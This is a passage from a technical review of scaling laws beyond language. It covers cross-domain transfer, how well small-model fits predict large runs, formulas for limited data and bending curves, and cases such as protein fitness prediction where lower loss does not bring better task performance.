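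The genome's small gap is surprising, since DNA has little in common with text. Barnett attributes this to the model finding little structure in the genome, as the high irreducible loss suggests. A file of random digits would also have a small gap, because a model would quickly learn the little there is to learn. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that two domains are similar, or that pre-training in one gives a useful model of the other.

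The fits are precise but cover a narrow range of conditions. The fine-tuning samples had at most 1,100 tokens, about two pages of text, and all the results come from one model size. Barnett suspects that larger models have smaller gaps, which would be consistent with the finding that $D_T$ grows with model size.

### Image models that learn to classify

One of the clearest results outside language comes from the image models that Henighan and colleagues trained to predict pixels. They fine-tuned the models trained on 32×32-pixel images to name the object in ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same resolution. They replaced each model's output layer with a simple classifier applied to the network's internal features, averaged over all the pixels, and then updated the whole network. For comparison, they trained identical networks from scratch.

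Both the classification loss and the error rate of the pre-trained models fell as a power law in model size, with no sign of leveling off even beyond 10 million parameters, where the pixel-prediction loss had nearly flattened. Pre-training barely helped the smallest models but helped the largest a lot, because networks of that size overfitted when trained on the labeled pictures alone. Larger pre-trained models also needed fewer fine-tuning steps.

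Classification kept improving even though the original loss barely moved. According to the fitted law, going from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the pixel loss by only 2 percent, from 2.41 to 2.36 nats per token. But each image has 3,072 tokens, so the improvement amounts to about 170 nats per image. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes at most $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats. A tiny change in the average loss can therefore include a lot of information about what a picture shows, although nothing guarantees that it will.

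Henighan and colleagues varied model size but fine-tuned on a dataset of fixed size, so their results do not show how many labeled pictures pre-training replaced. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, varied the size of their image classifiers from 2.5 million to 38 million parameters and used between 5 and 100 percent of both the pre-training and the fine-tuning pictures. Pre-training data had the greatest effect on performance, followed by model size and then fine-tuning data.

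For language models, Zhang and colleagues had usually found that model size mattered more than pre-training data. The difference may come from the domain or from the size of the models, since the largest image classifier was 26 times smaller than the smallest language model. The two groups also chose different formulas. Yang and colleagues added the three effects together, which implies that extra pre-training lowers the error by the same amount however many labeled images are available. That conflicts with the Python results, in which pre-training helped most when code was scarce.

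They also found an effect similar to ossification. In some runs, they used a smaller trained model to guide the training of a larger one, a form of distillation. This reduced the larger model's errors when pre-training data were scarce. Beyond a certain amount of data, the larger model did better without guidance, probably because imitating the smaller model held it back.

### From one protein objective to another

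Transfer can also occur between two ways of training on the same data. Cheng and colleagues tested whether next-token training helped a protein model learn masked prediction, and vice versa.

The benefit depended on which objective came first. Masked models that began with next-token training had a lower loss than those trained from scratch, and the advantage grew from 0.025 at 85 million parameters to 0.045 at 1.2 billion. For next-token models that began with masked training, the advantage fell from about 0.02 at 230 million parameters to almost zero at 1.7 billion. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a next-token model learns from every amino acid, while a masked model learns only from the hidden ones. Mixing both objectives in the same batch usually hurt performance.

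The masked loss also fell slightly faster with compute when training started from a next-token model, with an exponent of 0.038 instead of 0.034. An improvement that takes 10 times the compute from scratch would take about 7.7 times when starting from the next-token model. This comparison leaves out the compute used for next-token training, which can cancel the gain. Under the scaling law for masked models, a loss reduction of 0.045 at the largest budget is about what doubling the compute would achieve.

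To take the cost into account, Cheng and colleagues estimated the effective data transferred, as Hernandez and colleagues had done for Python:

$$D_T \approx 3.65 \times 10^{5} \times D_F^{0.137} \times N^{0.369}$$

Here $D_F$ and $D_T$ are in amino acids. The exponents are strikingly close to the 0.18 and 0.38 for text and Python, given how different the data are, but this could be a coincidence. For a model with 470 million parameters and 85 billion amino acids of masked training, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 18 billion. Pre-training is therefore equivalent to adding about a fifth of the data the model already has, compared with 250 times as much in the Python example, where the target data were scarce.

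Cheng and colleagues trained a model of exactly this size with next-token training on 21 billion amino acids, then masked training on 85 billion. They compared it with a model that used the same total compute for masked training alone. According to the formula, the 21 billion were equivalent to only about 18 billion of masked training, so the two models should have performed about equally. The model trained both ways scored 0.80 against 0.78 at predicting which amino acids touch in the folded protein, and 0.66 against 0.65 at classifying the protein's overall shape. The models tied at predicting fluorescence. Differences this small between one pair of models could be due to chance.

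### Text as a starting point for other domains

If training on text helped models learn other modalities, it would be especially valuable because text is so plentiful. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this with a model of 8.3 billion parameters that had trained only on text, for 100 billion tokens. They trained one copy on a further 10 billion tokens of text, 20 billion of images and 20 billion of audio, and another on 40 billion of text and 5 billion each of images and audio. They compared the losses with the predictions of their multimodal scaling law, which they had fitted only to models trained on all their modalities together from scratch.

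The law predicted the image and audio losses of both copies to within 2.6 percent. This suggests that learning text first had much the same effect as learning it alongside the other data. Under the law, text does not help with images overall, and for the copy with more images it makes the image data about 35 percent less useful. That figure combines describing images, which text helps, with generating them, which it hinders.

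This is only indirect evidence about transfer, because Khandelwal and colleagues compared the two copies with a formula, not with matching models trained from scratch. The errors could also hide a real effect. The fitted irreducible loss for images is 5.67 nats per token, so a 1 percent error is about 0.06 nats, more than the whole benefit of transfer in the protein experiments.

The new training could also worsen the model's performance on text. The text loss stayed close to the prediction when text made up four fifths of the additional data, but it jumped well above the prediction and did not settle when text made up only a fifth. A developer who adds new modalities to a text model may therefore have to keep training it on text.

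Robotics has the most to gain from transfer because robot data are so scarce. Many developers build robot policies, the models that choose a robot's actions, on vision-language models, which are trained on images and text. They hope the robot will then need fewer demonstrations to learn to recognize objects and follow instructions. To measure how much the pre-training helps, researchers could train the same network from scratch on the same demonstrations, at several dataset sizes, and calculate how many hours of robot data the pre-training replaces. Comparing the policy with an older, smaller one cannot isolate this effect, because the architecture and size also differ.

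Barnett speculates that the transfer gap between cheap data and robot data may largely determine how hard general-purpose robotics is, but did not measure it. The cat genome example suggests that measuring this gap could be misleading. Much of the variation in human demonstrations is unpredictable, so a model that predicts actions could have a small gap simply because the demonstrations contain little it can learn. The number of demonstrations needed to reach a given success rate on real tasks would be a safer measure.

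## How far small-model fits predict large models

Researchers fitted most of the curves described so far to runs they had already finished. Forecasters need a harder test, which is whether a law fitted to small runs predicts the result of a larger one. Few such tests exist outside language, and the larger run is seldom more than ten times the size of the runs used for the fit.

### The record of tests

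| What the law predicted | Size of the jump | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel model: accuracy on ImageNet | 5 times the compute | 46.39% predicted, 46.41% reached |
| Pixel model: distance between completed and real images | 5 times the compute | 244 predicted, 240 reached |
| World model of *Bleeding Edge*, 894 million parameters | 10 times the compute | Model size and data near the predicted optimum, with a gap in loss |
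| Text, image and audio model, 12.6 billion parameters | About 2 times the compute | All three losses within 2.6% |
| Driving model: data needed for a given error | 4 times the data | 4,793 hours predicted, 8,192 needed |
| Game-playing agents: skill rating | 10 times the compute | Off by about 6 percentage points of win rate |
| Game-playing agents: skill rating | 100 times the compute | About 80 rating points too high |
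| Masked protein model | 18 times the compute | Better than ESM-2 on a range of tasks |
| Chinchilla (text) | About 200 times the compute | Better than Gopher for the same compute |

The pixel predictions were the most exact. Yan and colleagues fitted their laws at budgets up to $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, then trained two new models with five times as much compute, one sized for classification and one for completing images. The fitted trend implied that the extra compute would raise accuracy by about 7 points, so the prediction could easily have been wrong. It was off by only 0.02 points, but that is probably smaller than the effect of a different random start, so the match was partly luck.

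The test of the world model is weaker than it looks. Pearce and colleagues chose the point on the large model's learning curve closest to the predicted loss, at about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The model's size and token count there were close to the predicted optimum, but the researchers trained no other model at that scale, so a somewhat smaller or larger one might have done better.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested their multimodal law on three new runs, which gave nine losses. Eight were within 2.6 percent of the prediction, and six of those were within 1.1 percent. Only the run with 12.6 billion parameters went beyond the fitted range. The other two changed the training procedure without increasing model size. They used copies of a text model that were then trained on images and sound. One of these runs produced the only large miss, a text loss 6.73 percent off the prediction.

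They also tested how the length of the jump affects accuracy, by fitting the law to their smaller models and predicting the losses of the 8.3-billion-parameter ones:

| Largest model in the fit | Jump in parameters | Worst error | Fitted irreducible loss for audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 9.5 times | 8.3% | 5.06 nats |
| 1.4 billion | 5.9 times | 6.9% | 5.04 nats |
| 2.9 billion | 2.9 times | 4.1% | 4.86 nats |
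| 4.9 billion | 1.7 times | 2.5% | 4.26 nats |

The last column shows a more serious mistake than the errors suggest. The first audio fit, which used only the two smallest model sizes, gave an exponent for model size of 4.25. A forecaster relying on it would have concluded that audio models would barely improve with more parameters. The fit to all the models gave an exponent of 0.32 and an irreducible loss of 4.37 nats.

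Over short extrapolations, scaling laws for text are not much more accurate than the best results above. Bryant and Liu refitted five published sets of language runs, each time holding out roughly the 10 percent of runs that used the most compute. With the standard formula, the typical error on the held-out runs was 2.3 percent for the Chinchilla experiments and 2.2 percent for Farseer. Language laws have been extrapolated further, though the 200-fold extrapolation to Chinchilla tested a recommended model size rather than a predicted loss.

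A 2 percent error in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under the Hoffmann formula, cutting Chinchilla's loss by 2 percent would take about three times the compute.

Forecasts usually extrapolate much further than these tests. Yan and colleagues project that a pixel model at 64×64 resolution would reach 84.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet with $10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly 3,000 times the compute of their largest check. They warn that the projection assumes stable exponents and that models with many billions of parameters may scale differently.

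### Why extrapolation must fail somewhere

The pixel projection adds about 11 points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in compute. If the line continued, accuracy would pass 100 percent at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Similarly, a power law for text without an irreducible constant eventually predicts a loss below the randomness of the text. A better curve would fix both problems.

Henighan and colleagues noticed a conflict between their compute and data laws that is harder to see, because each law fits well. The data law gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with $D$ tokens, however large it is and however much compute it uses. The compute law gives the lowest loss for a compute budget $C$. To compare the two, they used the amount of data that the compute-optimal split assigns to each budget. For 16×16 images, the best model size grew as $C^{0.74}$, so the data grew only as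 $C^{0.26}$, and doubling the data took about 15 times the compute.

The compute law and the data law are then both straight lines on a logarithmic plot of reducible loss against compute. Kaplan's exponents for text show why the lines must meet. Under the compute law, loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.050}$. Under the data law, it falls with dataset size $D$ as $D^{-0.095}$, which is equivalent to $C^{-0.026}$ because $D$ grows as $C^{0.27}$. The compute law starts at a higher loss but falls almost twice as fast. Beyond the point where the lines cross, it predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

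The crossing point is very uncertain. If the compute law predicts a loss 20 percent above the data law's at the largest budget so far, the lines cross at about 1,800 times that budget with Kaplan's exponents. Raising the exponent for how model size grows with compute by 5 percent moves the crossing to about 700 times the budget, and lowering it by 5 percent moves it to about 6,200 times. Henighan and colleagues varied the exponent by the same 5 percent for images and concluded that such projections are extremely sensitive to it.

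One suggestion is that training becomes more efficient as models grow, until one pass over the data is as good as many. The curve relating loss to compute would then bend to follow the scaling law for dataset size.

Later work points to a simpler explanation for the crossing. In the standard formula, with separate terms for parameters and data, the compute-optimal loss and the data limit both fall as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so they never cross. If the data grow as $C^{0.5}$, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, Kaplan's data law falls as $C^{-0.048}$, nearly the same rate as the compute law. Most of the conflict therefore came from an exponent for model size that was too high. In new domains, checking for a crossing can expose a wrong exponent without a larger training run.

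### When unique data run out

Parallel lines still assume an endless supply of new data. Bryant and Liu's formula drops this assumption by separating the number of unique examples, $D$, from the number seen in training, $T$, which counts repeats:

$$L = \frac{E + hL_0}{1+h}, \qquad h = aN^{-\alpha} + bT^{-\beta} + cN^{\gamma}D^{-\delta}$$

$L_0$ is the loss from random guessing. The three terms of $h$ describe a model that is too small, one that has trained too little, and one that overfits because it is too large for its data. The formula behaves much like the standard one when $h$ is small and every example is new, but the loss levels off at $L_0$ when $h$ is large.

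With a fixed dataset, the overfitting term grows with model size while the first term shrinks, so the ratio of the overfitting term to the first term grows as $N^{\alpha+\gamma}$. An overfitting term that is 1 percent of the first term in the largest fitted model would be hardly noticeable in a fit to the small models. With the values Bryant and Liu use in an illustration, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, it would be 48 percent of the first term in a model 100 times as large, and more than three times the first term in a model 1,000 times as large.

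The same illustration shows how scarce data would raise the loss. If data are free, the best use of a certain budget is to train a 5.2-billion-parameter model for one pass over 320 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 2.14. If obtaining each token uses as much of the budget as $10^{13}$ FLOP, as expert labels or simulations might, the best model has 210 million parameters and makes about 1,250 passes over 860 million tokens, and its loss is 2.66.

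Bryant and Liu compared formulas by predicting the runs with the most compute in nine sets of experiments. Seven of the sets are listed here. An error of 0.02 means that predictions were typically about 2 percent off:

| Training runs | Standard formula | Data-constrained formula | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, text seen once | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.067 |
| Farseer, text seen once | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.104 |
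| Language models with repeated text | 0.093 | 0.060 | 0.095 |
| TinyStories | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.336 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.138 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.331 | 0.127 | 0.308 |
| Simulated flow through porous material | 0.322 | 0.169 | 0.411 |

The standard formula was far less accurate on images and physics than on the first two sets of text. Repetition probably explains much of this gap, because the errors were also large for text that the models saw many times. The new formula reduced the error in most cases, but its errors of 8 to 17 percent on images and physics are still too large for a precise forecast. On TinyStories, an older formula for repeated data was more accurate than both, with an error of 0.079.

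### Curves that bend

The last column of the table tests a more flexible idea. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed joining several power laws smoothly into one curve:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,B_1(x)\,B_2(x)\cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x) = \frac{1}{\left[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right]^{c_i f_i}}$$

Here $y$ is the loss or another measure of performance, and $x$ is the quantity being scaled. Each of the $n$ factors $B_i$ adds one break to the curve. Break $i$ is at $x = d_i$, where the slope changes by $c_i$, and a smaller $f_i$ makes the change sharper. Without breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law plus a constant. The breaks let it also describe a skill that a model learns suddenly, or a measure that gets worse before it improves.

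A break far above the fitted range barely changes the losses within it. Suppose reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.10, which drops to 0.02 at 100 times the compute of the largest training run, with $f = 0.5$. The break changes the reducible loss at the largest run by only 0.0004 percent, while Khandelwal and colleagues saw differences of up to 0.3 percent between runs that differed only in their random start. Even a test at ten times the compute would show a change of only 0.04 percent. At 10,000 times the compute, the simple law would predict that 40 percent of the largest run's reducible loss remains, but the actual figure would be 58 percent.

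Experiments show the same limit. Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. Their formula predicted the results for larger datasets only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past that point.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the formula so that model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate can all vary together. They tested it on a puzzle in which a network must learn to tell whether an odd number of four bits, hidden among 40, are ones. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, yet the formula predicted its later improvement. In noise-free simulations, however, the formula could predict past a break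 only if some of the fitted points were close enough to that break.

Both formulas did well in their inventors' own comparisons. The 2022 formula gave the best extrapolation in 69 percent of image classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks. The 2026 formula did so in 61 and 89 percent, respectively, against a partly different set of alternatives. But Bryant and Liu found that a broken law with two breaks predicted large runs worse than the standard formula in most of their tests. They note that researchers usually fit broken laws to a single combined measure of scale, which doesn't distinguish model size from data. They did not test the 2026 formula, which keeps model size and data separate.

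Flexibility alone does not make a formula better at prediction. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues compared their formula with three simplified versions that can approximate the same curves equally well if given enough breaks. On language runs that varied model size, training length and unique data, the full formula had a typical error of 0.8 percent, and the simplified ones had 1.5 to 2.0 percent. A good fit to existing runs is therefore weak evidence about larger ones. A law with two breaks also has nine constants, and many studies outside language have too few runs to estimate that many.

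### Untuned large models and unusual tiny ones

The best training settings, including the learning rate, change with model size. Khandelwal and colleagues set the learning rate with a published rule, after trials showed that it gave close to the lowest loss. For training on 100 billion tokens, the rule gives 0.0044 for their smallest model and 0.0004 for their largest. A laboratory that tuned the learning rate only on the smallest model would therefore train the largest at 11 times the rule's value.

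Poorly tuned training settings make a large model perform worse than the scaling law predicts. Pearce and colleagues suspect that this explains the gap in loss for their world model, because they lacked the resources to tune its learning rate and batch size thoroughly. They may be right, but poor tuning could also explain almost any disappointing large run. Finding out whether the settings or the law was at fault would require tuning the large model, which takes several times as much compute as the original test.

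Very small models can deviate from the trend. Henighan and colleagues found that image and video models with about 10,000 parameters did worse than their scaling laws predicted, except on 8×8 images. A 32×32 image or a video clip contains thousands of tokens, so these models had only a few parameters per token, and the researchers think they could not handle such long sequences.

Including such models makes the fitted curve too steep. Suppose the true exponent for model size is 0.13, as for 32×32 images, and a researcher draws a line between two models that differ 100-fold in size. If the smaller model's reducible loss is 20 percent too high, the measured exponent is 0.17. For a model 1,000 times larger than the bigger of the two, the line predicts that 31 percent of the bigger model's reducible loss will remain, but the true figure is 41 percent. Leaving out the smallest models avoids this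 error but narrows the range of the fit. Researchers should decide which models to exclude before they see the forecast, because the choice can change the result so much.

### What held-out tests and intervals can show

A scaling law's measured error depends heavily on which runs are held out of the fit. When Khandelwal and colleagues held out one of their middle model sizes, the law's worst error was 2.3 percent. When they fitted only the two smallest sizes and predicted the largest, it was 8.3 percent. Only the second test resembles a forecast, because the first shows just that the curve is smooth between known points.

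*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods produce a single best curve, with no measure of uncertainty. When researchers do give an interval, they often calculate it by refitting the law to random samples of the same runs. This measures how much the result depends on noise and on the choice of runs, but it assumes that the formula is right.

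Bryant and Liu's results on handwritten digits show that a stable fit can still predict the largest runs poorly. When they refitted the standard formula to 200 random samples, its typical error on those runs stayed between 0.328 and 0.334, or about a third, in 95 percent of the samples.

They recommend another method, conformal prediction, which bases the interval on the errors for runs left out of the fit. This is safer because those errors include the effect of any fault in the formula that shows up in those runs. But its guarantee depends on new runs resembling the ones left out, which is doubtful for a run 1,000 times larger. Neither kind of interval accounts for new training methods, which may have contributed to the faster fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss in 2026.

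Small uncertainties in the irreducible loss also matter more as models improve. For 8×8 images, Henighan and colleagues estimated this loss at 599 nats per image from the data law and 602 from the compute law. The 3-nat difference is only about half a percent, but their best models were already within a few nats of the limit, so it is about as large as all the improvement that remained.

A more direct check is to test the forecasting method on existing runs, extrapolating as far as the planned forecast would. For a 1,000-fold forecast, a laboratory would set aside every run that used more than a thousandth of its largest budget and fit the law to the rest. The protein experiments of Cheng and colleagues spanned a factor of 1,000, which would leave a single budget for the fit. The budgets in the jet study spanned only a factor of ten, which would leave none.

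## Whether lower loss brings better performance on tasks

An accurate forecast of a model's loss can still mislead people who want to use the model, because they care about how well it performs tasks. Protein models are a well-documented example. Their loss falls steadily as they grow, but beyond a certain size they become worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein.

### Larger protein models and mutations

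Biologists measure the effects of mutations by making thousands of variants of one protein and testing each one, for example by tracking how fast cells that depend on it grow. They call the result the variant's fitness. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, collects more than 200 of these experiments.

A language model can predict fitness without training on any measurements. With a masked model, researchers hide one amino acid and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the mutant and to the natural amino acid:

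$$\text{score} = \ln p_{\text{mutant}} - \ln p_{\text{natural}}$$

A score near zero means the model assigns the two about equal probability, which suggests a harmless mutation. A very negative score suggests a damaging mutation, because natural proteins rarely contain damaging changes. Researchers then compare the order of the mutations by score with their order in the experiment, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

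Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, compared models on 154 experiments with about 487,000 single mutations. ESM-2 comes in six sizes, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, and the version with 650 million predicted fitness better than those with 3 billion and 15 billion. Other families show the same pattern, so one badly trained large model could not explain all of these results. ProGen3's models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters beat those with 10 billion and 46 billion, and xTrimoPGLM's version with 3 billion beat those with 10 billion and 100 billion.

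### Overconfidence in the natural sequence

Hou and colleagues trace the decline to the probability a model gives to the natural sequence. Larger models have lower loss, so they tend to give natural proteins higher probabilities. The probabilities of the 20 amino acids must add up to one, so raising the probability of the natural amino acid lowers the combined probability of the other 19.

The table shows the effect at one position, on the simplifying assumption that the model divides the remaining probability equally among the 19 alternatives:

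| Probability of the natural amino acid | Loss (nats) | Score of every mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | −2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −7.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −9.9 |

A model rates every mutation as harmless if it has learned nothing and as disastrous if it is completely confident. Lowering all the scores equally would not change their order, so the ranking must get worse because scores fall more at some positions than at others. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats, but it lowers the scores by 2.3, more than raising it from 0.05 to 0.30 does. Training therefore does little to make these differences accurate in a very confident model.

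PTEN, a human protein studied closely for its role in cancer, shows both extremes. One experiment measured how mutations in PTEN affected cell growth, and another measured how they affected the protein's stability. In both, about 20 percent of the mutations were clearly harmful and formed a separate group from the rest. The smallest ESM-2 model gave most mutations scores near zero. The largest gave most of them strongly negative scores because it assigned a probability close to one to the natural amino acid at nearly every position. The 150-million-parameter model reproduced the two groups, and its scores correlated with growth at 0.55 and with stability at 0.46. Both correlations were below 0.3 for the smallest and largest models.

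Across the 154 experiments, accuracy peaked when a model gave the natural amino acids a probability of about 0.3, which corresponds to a loss of 1.2 nats. At that level, ESM-2 models of every size did about equally well. The 650-million-parameter model did best overall because it placed more proteins near the peak than the larger models did.

To find out why a moderate probability works best, Hou and colleagues used models trained on a single protein family (one protein and its evolutionary relatives). The probabilities in these models directly reflect which positions evolution has preserved. ESM models agreed most closely with the single-family models at moderate probabilities, and the closer the agreement, the better the ESM models predicted fitness. The largest ESM-2 model was poor at identifying sensitive positions. In the tenth of positions where it was most confident, an average of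 9.0 of the 19 possible mutations were harmful, compared with 12.8 for EVE, a single-family model.

A general model's confidence also depends on factors unrelated to fitness. The five ESM-1v models share a design and a dataset and differ only in the random choices made during training. For about 10 percent of the proteins, their losses differed by more than 0.5 nats. One protein had a loss of 1.1 nats in one model and 2.3 nats in another.

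The evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational, because nobody changed a model's confidence while keeping everything else the same. But the mechanism also explains why viral proteins are an exception, with larger models predicting their fitness better. Viral proteins are rare in the training data, so even the large models have not yet become overconfident about them. The mechanism explains ProGen3 less well. Next-token models such as ProGen3 showed a weaker peak, and their accuracy at the peak was fairly low, perhaps because they can use the amino acids on only one side of a mutation at a time, as Hou and colleagues suggest.

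Models can also get good results with little compute. Eris (2026), in *No Generation without Representation*, trained a next-token model with 309 million parameters in 40 GPU-hours. Its correlation on ProteinGym was 0.39, competitive with masked models trained with 50 to 200 times as much compute.

### What larger protein models do better

Protein models can also design proteins, and Profluent tested in the laboratory whether cells could produce those designed by its ProGen3 models. Cells typically produced them at levels similar to those of natural proteins from the same family, whatever the model's size. But the largest model generated more variety, with 59 percent more distinct proteins than the 3-billion-parameter model and 198 percent more than the 339-million-parameter model. Proteins counted as distinct if they shared less than about 30 percent of their amino acids. By these figures,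 the first ninefold increase in size raised the number of distinct proteins by about 87 percent, and a further fifteenfold increase raised it by 59 percent, so the returns were shrinking but still substantial. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, the paper on these models, also reports that larger ones produced viable proteins from many more families.

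Larger ProGen3 models also gained more from further training on laboratory measurements. The largest model's correlation with measured fitness rose from 0.33 to 0.67. This is consistent with the overconfidence explanation, since training on measurements removes the need to infer fitness from the probability of the natural sequence. The large model may already have contained useful information that the usual score could not extract.

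However, laboratory data can greatly improve small models too. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, used a family of models with about 120 million parameters. Without measurements, the best average correlation was 0.38. A linear regression on the models' internal features raised it to 0.52 with 10 percent of each experiment's measurements, and to about 0.675 with 80 percent. Other mutations at the same positions could appear in the training data, which made the test easier than it sounds. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with ProGen3, but these results show that a correlation of 0.67 does not in itself require a large model.

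Catrina, Bepler and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Distillation*, found another way to use what large models have learned. They start with the features of a smaller model from the same family and add only what the larger model contributes beyond them. They reason that a small model has room only for features that many proteins share, while a large model mixes those features with more specialized ones. With this method, the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 model became the best of its family on ProteinGym. Its loss had not changed, so the earlier decline came at least partly from how researchers used the model.

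More data also has uneven effects. Spinner and colleagues compared 14 models trained on yearly versions of the UniRef100 protein database, from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy rose overall but fell between 2018 and 2021, even though the database gained about a billion sequences in that time. They conclude that the models have not reached the limit of what they can learn from protein data. That conclusion is tentative because they compared only one model per year, and the ESM-1v results show how much models can differ by chance.

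The gains were clearest for proteins with many known relatives. For beta-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6 as the database grew. A regression trained on a single laboratory experiment reached about 0.6 with any of the yearly models, while predictions made without measurements reached that level only around 2020. But the experiments had tested nearly the same mutations, so the regression's training data already included another laboratory's measurements of most of the test mutations.

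### Games and simulated video

Lower loss went with better performance much more consistently in games. Pearce and colleagues reanalyzed the Atari and NetHack experiments of Tuyls and colleagues. In every game they examined, scores rose as loss fell, with a correlation stronger than −0.94.

They also tested their own world models of *Bleeding Edge*. At several points in its training, each model generated 1,024 ten-second videos from real images and controller actions, and they compared these videos with the actual recordings. Loss had a correlation of 0.77 with one measure of the difference between generated and real video, and 0.83 with another. The only clear exceptions to this pattern were two early versions of the largest model.

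Results like these would be valuable in robotics, where measuring loss takes almost no effort but testing a robot takes days. But the correlations include models at very different stages of training, so they may mainly show that poorly trained models perform poorly. A high correlation over a wide range of losses does not show whether the next small reduction in loss will improve performance, which is what a forecaster needs to know. With a correlation of 0.8, a straight line accounts for only 64 percent of the variation in video quality.

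The game-playing models also learned by imitating programs that play well, so closer imitation could directly raise their scores. A model that perfectly predicted the actions of average human players would play only as well as they do. Recordings can also leave out what the task requires, as in the driving study, where predictions kept improving after the driving had stopped getting better.

### One image model, two best sizes

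Loss can also fail to show which model size to build, because the best split of compute between model size and data depends on the task. The pixel-prediction models of Yan and colleagues illustrate this. For images of 32×32 pixels, they project the following best sizes:

| Compute (FLOP) | Classification: parameters | Classification: images | Completion: parameters | Completion: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
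| $10^{23}$ | 11.6 billion | 1.4 billion | 3.3 billion | 4.9 billion |
| $10^{24}$ | 39.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 9.9 billion | 16.4 billion |

At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the best model for completing images is a quarter of the size of the best classifier and trains on four times as many images. Yan and colleagues' fitted exponents for data are 0.51 for completion and 0.44 for classification, so ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times as much data for completion and 2.8 times as much for classification. They overstate this difference in growth rates when they write that data should grow three to five times faster for generation than for classification. The factor of three to five is the ratio of the number of images required for completion to the number required for classification at the same large budget.

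The exponent for pixel loss was 0.45, almost the same as for classification. A developer who used the loss to choose a model size would therefore get a reasonable classifier but a model too large for completing images. Yan and colleagues suggest that a classifier eventually has enough examples of each kind of object, while a model that fills in missing pixels also has to learn textures and rare details. The NetHack results showed a similar mismatch between loss and score.

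The two tasks also benefit differently from higher resolution. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, going from 32×32 to 64×64 pixels raises the projected classification accuracy only modestly, from 79 to 85 percent, but cuts the projected distance between completed and real images from 327 to 93. For comparison, real images merely shrunk to 64×64 pixels are at a distance of about 50 from the originals. All these projections go far beyond the compute the researchers tested, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size.

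### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

The most evidence on this question comes from language models, and much of it from multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five families of models on twelve benchmarks. They measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute at each step of the calculation from the model's probabilities to its accuracy.

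On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer rose predictably with compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed answers reduced that share of questions to about 40 percent. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

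A larger model can have a lower loss on the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still choose a wrong one, because the wrong answer's probability can rise faster. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model's loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would also need to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale.

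Mutation scores have the same weakness. The loss on a natural protein depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the amino acids that are actually there, while a mutation's score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the alternatives, which training shapes only indirectly.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable curve in only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other tasks, performance fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve or had no trend.

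Lower loss may still have helped on the other 61 percent, since a sudden jump is an improvement even though it is hard to extrapolate. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which the average over dozens of benchmarks followed a clearer trend than individual tasks did. A forecaster can therefore be more confident when predicting a broad average than when predicting one particular skill.

The details of a test can also change how performance on it varies with scale. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell with scale in one study but improved smoothly in another. The studies used different models and task formats, and one gave fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check for a predictable trend in their own setup rather than rely on someone else's.

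### When loss is a good guide

Loss is most informative about capabilities when the models being compared were trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that language models with the same pre-training loss have the same capabilities if their training data are the same, even when their size, design or tokenizer differs. This makes loss useful for choosing between two designs, but it does not show how capabilities will change when loss falls further.

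ESM-2 protein models of different sizes predicted fitness about equally well when they gave a protein the same moderate probability, so equal loss went with equal performance. But performance peaked at that level and declined as the loss fell further, which shows that loss can be closely related to performance without lower loss always being better.

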